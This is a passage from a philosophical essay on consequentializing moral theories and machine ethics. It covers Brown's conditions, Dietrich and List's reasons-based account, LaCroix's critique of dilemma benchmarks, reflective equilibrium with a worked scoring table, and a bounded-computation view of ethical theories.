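Abe should keep his promise if *p* is above 2. If a hundred other promises were at stake, *p* would have to be above 100. A rule that forbids breaking a promise however many others are at stake needs an infinite *p*, or a separate top layer as in MARS. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder (2017) mentions the infinite version for a ban on lying. The layer works better because, if every lie is infinitely bad, two lies are no worse than one, and someone who has to lie once has no reason to avoid lying again.

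The extra penalty *w* for killing in the trolley case works the same way, as do the 5 points that Tennant and colleagues' Deontological learner loses for defecting on a cooperator.

A consequentialist can also copy another theory's verdicts mechanically, without thinking about promises or killing, by ranking the outcomes of the acts that the theory permits above the outcomes of the acts that it forbids, for each choice. Other theories can copy verdicts too. For example, a Kantian who holds that right acts show proper respect for humanity can match utilitarianism by assuming that an act shows respect exactly when it maximises pleasure. If a theory can be made to give a set of verdicts this easily, giving them is weak evidence for it.

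How much this matters depends on why someone builds the copy. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own deontological theory so that he can apply decision theory to cases with imperfect information. He doesn't need the copy to be true, and neither does a programmer who turns a duty into a reward. Portmore wants a theory that people could believe, so he looks for independent reasons for the ranking. In Abe's case, Portmore argues that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, a claim that many opponents of consequentialism also accept. This gives the ranking some support besides the verdict it was built to give.

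### Verdicts that no ranking can copy

Brown argues that some theories resist the procedure. On his definition, consequentialism requires exactly one ranking of all possible outcomes, with ties allowed, such that an act is right whenever no available outcome ranks higher than its own. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A theory that breaks it |
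|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | People with the same options have the same permissions | Each person must keep their own promises |
| No moral dilemmas | Every choice includes a permitted option | Violating a right is always wrong, even when every option violates one |
| Dominance | If *x* is permitted and *y* is forbidden in one choice, *y* is forbidden in every choice that includes *x* | Any outcome that is good enough is permitted |

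Brown illustrates the third condition with a theory that permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the highest available well-being. If the options offer 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the theory permits the option with 100 and forbids the one with 80. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the cut-off falls to 80 and the theory permits both. The first case requires 100 to rank above 80, but the second requires them to tie.

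Two of the rules in earlier examples break the same condition. Under HERA's Pareto principle, removing an option can make a forbidden option permissible, because no remaining option dominates it. Under Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting, an agent with a credence of 0.7 in utilitarianism switches the trolley to save five people, but does nothing once the designer adds a doomsday option the agent would never choose. No single ranking of outcomes can reproduce either pattern of verdicts.

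The other two limits are easier to dispute. Portmore counts Abe's personal ranking as consequentialist, while Brown objects that too many such rankings fit the same verdicts. Comparing an outcome for Abe with an outcome for Bert affects neither man's choices, so the comparison can go either way, and no single ranking deserves to be called "the good". For dilemmas, Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Every option is then wrong because another ranks above it. Brown does not accept circular rankings, and Dreier thinks theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway.

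Brown regards the limits as good news for consequentialism, because a doctrine that fitted every possible set of verdicts would have no content.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, describe a theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. This description includes the theory's reasons as well as its verdicts.

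An example from the economist Amartya Sen concerns a dinner party where it is rude to take the biggest slice of cake on offer. If the host offers a large, a medium and a small slice, a guest may take the medium or the small one. If the host offers only the medium and the small slice, the guest must take the small one. No ranking of the slices gives both verdicts, because medium and small would have to tie in the first case but not in the second. A simple theory based on the slices' properties does give both. The only property that matters is being the biggest slice on offer, and a slice without it beats a slice with it.

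A modeller could keep the ranking by treating "the medium slice when it is the biggest" and "the medium slice when a bigger one is available" as different options. Dietrich and List object that if every option includes a full description of its situation, a ranking can trivially fit any verdicts. For example, five options form ten pairs, and there are 1,024 ways to choose one option from each pair. Only 120 of these fit a strict ranking. If the modeller may redescribe an option every time it appears, all 1,024 do.

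Two theories can also agree on every verdict but disagree about what makes an act right. One might hold that an act is right because it maximises pleasure, and another that it is right because God wills it, and that God wills people to maximise pleasure. Portmore points out that a follower of the second theory would have to accept that torturing children was right if they came to believe that God willed it, whereas a follower of the first would not.

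Dreier thinks the choice between theories matters little when they agree on every possible verdict. He compares such theories to two ways of stating the temperature of boiling water, 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares why an act is right should care which theory is correct. Philosophers of science have a similar disagreement about whether it matters which of two theories is true if they predict the same observations.

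Christopher Howard and Portmore agree that you must not kill one stranger to stop the mafia from killing five others, but they disagree about whether a consequentialized theory can explain why. The verdict can't settle that disagreement, since both accept it. Howard argues that the theory gives a self-indulgent reason, your preference not to be the one who kills, when the real reason is the value of the person you would kill. Portmore answers that the victim's value can explain why you ought to prefer not to kill, which then explains why killing is wrong.

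For machines, reasons matter even on Dreier's view, because designers can check only a limited number of cases. In Rautenbach and Keet's example, the railway's system should switch the track under both utilitarianism, to save lives, and egoism, to avoid bad headlines. The two theories could give different verdicts on an accident that nobody would hear of, but a designer who had checked only the track case would have no warning of the difference.

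Agreement between theories can still support a verdict. Derek Parfit argued that his favoured versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism (which requires acts to be justifiable to everyone they affect) largely coincide. He compared them to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. Such agreement would be some evidence for the shared verdicts, but weaker evidence if philosophers adjusted the theories to make them agree.

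### Are dilemmas a fair test?

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of test items with a measure of success, such as the share of images a program labels correctly. LaCroix's main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It had collected nearly 40 million data points by the time its results appeared. Software that scores well on these data agrees with average opinion, but LaCroix argues that researchers often mistake the score for a measure of how ethical the software is.

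Philosophers, by contrast, change the details of a dilemma until people's judgments change, then try to explain which detail made the difference. Their explanation applies only to people whose intuitions differ between the cases. Foot was writing about abortion, and one advantage of her runaway tram example is that few readers already have strong opinions about it. LaCroix holds that a moral dilemma has no right answer by design, and that scoring a machine's answer is therefore a category mistake.

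Backward search can use dilemmas in the way LaCroix recommends. No value of *w* in the trolley model could match Thomson's judgments about both the bystander and the surgeon, and this failure showed that the model was missing a fact. Finding this out did not require assuming that either judgment was correct or computing a score.

LaCroix also criticises Bonnemains and colleagues, who wrote that classic dilemmas seem a legitimate starting point for designing automated ethical judgment. Their work is a poor example of benchmarking, because their drone model does not grade anything and they list the subjective choices behind its verdicts. LaCroix's objection applies better to Badea, who calls a system correct if it makes the decision we want.

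The claim that dilemmas have no right answer also seems too strong. Thomson's argument works because nearly every reader is confident that the surgeon may not operate. And a dilemma can test a program even if nobody knows the right answer, because we can check whether the program applies a theory such as utilitarianism faithfully whether or not the theory is correct. LaCroix says in a footnote that dilemmas could validate a machine if such a theory were known to be correct, but this check doesn't require that knowledge.

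Someone who denies that there are objective moral facts might defend surveys as the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that surveys are the right tool for maximising social acceptability, but he wants researchers to be clear that they are measuring acceptability. He worries that a carmaker could otherwise advertise a vehicle as ethical because it did well on a set of trolley problems.

### When the verdict comes first

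Suppose a company has already decided that its care robot will bring more alcohol to Mia, the injured alcoholic in Rautenbach and Keet's example. It looks through their four base theories, finds that Kantianism supports serving her, and announces that its robot is Kantian. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term "ethics shopping" for choosing principles to fit conduct already decided on.

The company's defence is circular because the company accepted the theory only to justify the verdict. It could also have found support for the opposite decision, since utilitarianism requires the robot to refuse. Finding a supporting theory is no evidence for the verdict or the theory if the searcher would have found one for whichever verdict they wanted.

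But people do reasonably reject theories because of their verdicts. A theory that told the surgeon to operate would lose most of its supporters. John Rawls described a method that allows for this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which he called reflective equilibrium:

1. Start with moral judgments that you hold with confidence.
2. Look for principles that would explain them.
3. Where a judgment and a principle conflict, revise whichever you have less reason to keep.
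4. Continue until they fit together.

In wide reflective equilibrium, the judgments and principles must also fit a person's other beliefs. Portmore builds his rankings this way. Suppose that, according to a theory, you should turn your daughter in to the police, but you judge that you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't. Portmore assumes that a morally better act always has a higher-ranked outcome, so one of the two judgments has to change. The mechanical procedure would simply move the outcome in which you turn her in up the ranking to match the theory.

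Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model of reflective equilibrium in 2021. It trades off three aims: account (how well the theory fits a person's current judgments), systematicity (how much the theory explains with few principles) and faithfulness (how close the current judgments stay to the ones the person started with).

A simplified calculation illustrates the trade-off without using the model's own formulas. Someone begins with Thomson's three judgments: the bystander may turn the trolley, the surgeon may not operate, and the bystander may turn the trolley even when the side track loops back. Their theory has two principles, which add a penalty of 1 for killing and a penalty of 5 for using a person as a means. It agrees with the first two judgments but forbids turning the trolley in the loop case.

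Let account be the share of current judgments that the theory gives, systematicity 1 divided by the number of principles, and faithfulness the share of original judgments that the person has kept. The last two columns give the weighted totals, with the weights in the same order:

| Response to the loop | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Weights 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | Weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
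| Live with the conflict | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Change the judgment | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Add an exception to the theory | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The person gives up the judgment about the loop under the first set of weights, but keeps it and accepts a more complicated theory under the second. A second person, who believed from the start that turning the trolley on the loop was wrong, keeps the theory with two principles under either set of weights because it already fits all their judgments. The two people end up agreeing under the first set but not under the second.

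With this method, people who begin with different judgments can each reach a coherent position, and someone who begins with prejudices might only make them more systematic. Giving less weight to faithfulness reduces this risk but also makes it easier for an elegant theory to override a correct judgment.

Reflective equilibrium answers the charge of circularity, provided that the verdict is open to revision. A backward search carries out only its second step. The search becomes part of a justification if the searcher also checks the theory against other cases and would give up the original verdict if the theory did badly on them. A company that would never change its mind about serving Mia is not justifying its verdict in this way, even if it uses the same software. The ethicists who train GenEth come closer to reflective equilibrium, because when two of their verdicts conflict they must either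 withdraw one or name a difference between the cases.

The description of the case must be open to revision too. In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) notes that deliberation often reveals unnoticed features of a situation, and that weights learned for the old description may not suit the new one. He also proposes training a system on cases where following a principle leads to a clearly indefensible result. Such failures are usually more informative than successes, because many rival theories get an easy case right. Even then, defenders can often save the principle by changing another assumption, as Brown's consequentialist does by changing the account of what makes outcomes good.

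### Theories as ways to save computation

In the workshop paper *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) treat ethical theories as strategies for agents with limited time, information and computing power, and suggest that the theories may not be competing accounts of what is right. An agent with these limits has to choose its breadth (how many individuals and relationships it considers separately) and its depth (how many steps ahead it looks).

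If breadth is *b* and depth is *H*, their simplest model of the cost is:

- *αb* + *βbH*ᵖ

where *α*, *β* and *p* are constants. If all three are 1 and the budget is 120, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 11 steps ahead, but one with a breadth of 40 can look only 2 steps ahead. Kanwal and colleagues place the theories as follows:

| Theory | Breadth | Depth | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | high | moderate | add up everyone's welfare |
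| Deontology | moderate | moderate | rule out some actions before comparing the rest |
| Contractualism | low | high | judge a plan by the person who does worst under it |
| Virtue ethics | very low | none | follow habits learned earlier |
| Care ethics | local | moderate | concentrate on close relationships |

They demonstrate the effect of depth with a social network of two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links the two groups. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Including the connector quickly reduces the spread of polarisation, but it also causes resentment that slowly reaches the whole network. The published scores, where higher is better, are:

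| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| no limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

In a new calculation from their equations, the verdict changes between six and seven steps. With six, the scores are −0.504 for sanctioning only the extremists and −0.460 for sanctioning the connector too. With seven, they are −0.531 and −0.539. Breadth can also change the verdict. If the model groups the extremists and the connector together, the moderator has to treat them alike and cannot choose the better option, however many steps ahead it looks.

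If Kanwal and colleagues are right, getting the desired verdict in one case shows only that a theory works under that case's demands. The theory could do badly when more people are affected or when harm takes longer to appear, and a machine with more computing power might need a different theory. Two people with the same values could also disagree about a dilemma because one looked further ahead. A backward search would have another setting to vary, since someone who wanted the connector sanctioned could get that verdict by limiting the moderator to six steps, without changing any values.

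The main objection is that the framework already resembles consequentialism, because it assumes a fixed measure of welfare and judges each strategy by how close it comes to the best possible total. Deontology appears in it as a way to shorten the search, but a deontologist would refuse to cut up the healthy patient even with unlimited time to calculate.

Contractualism raises the same difficulty. Suppose one plan gives two people 10 and 1 units of welfare, and another gives them 4 and 3. The first plan has the higher total, 11 to 7, but the second leaves the worst-off person with 3 units instead of 1, so the choice depends on whether we compare totals or the position of the worst off. More computing power would not remove this disagreement. Kanwal and colleagues accept that theories differ in how they combine welfare, and that people can disagree about welfare itself, so limited resources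 can explain only some moral disagreements.

The evidence for the framework is also indirect. Kanwal and colleagues cite psychological studies in which time pressure or mental load disrupts deeper moral reasoning, and others in which people with broad moral concern do not necessarily deliberate more carefully. These studies suggest that breadth of concern and depth of reasoning are separate and that both take effort, but they do not show that utilitarianism or contractualism is a strategy for managing that effort. Kanwal and colleagues describe their placement of the theories as schematic.

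The network example shows that a short horizon can reverse a verdict, but the reversal depends on how much resentment the modeller assumes. If sanctions cause no resentment, the same equations favour sanctioning the connector at every depth.
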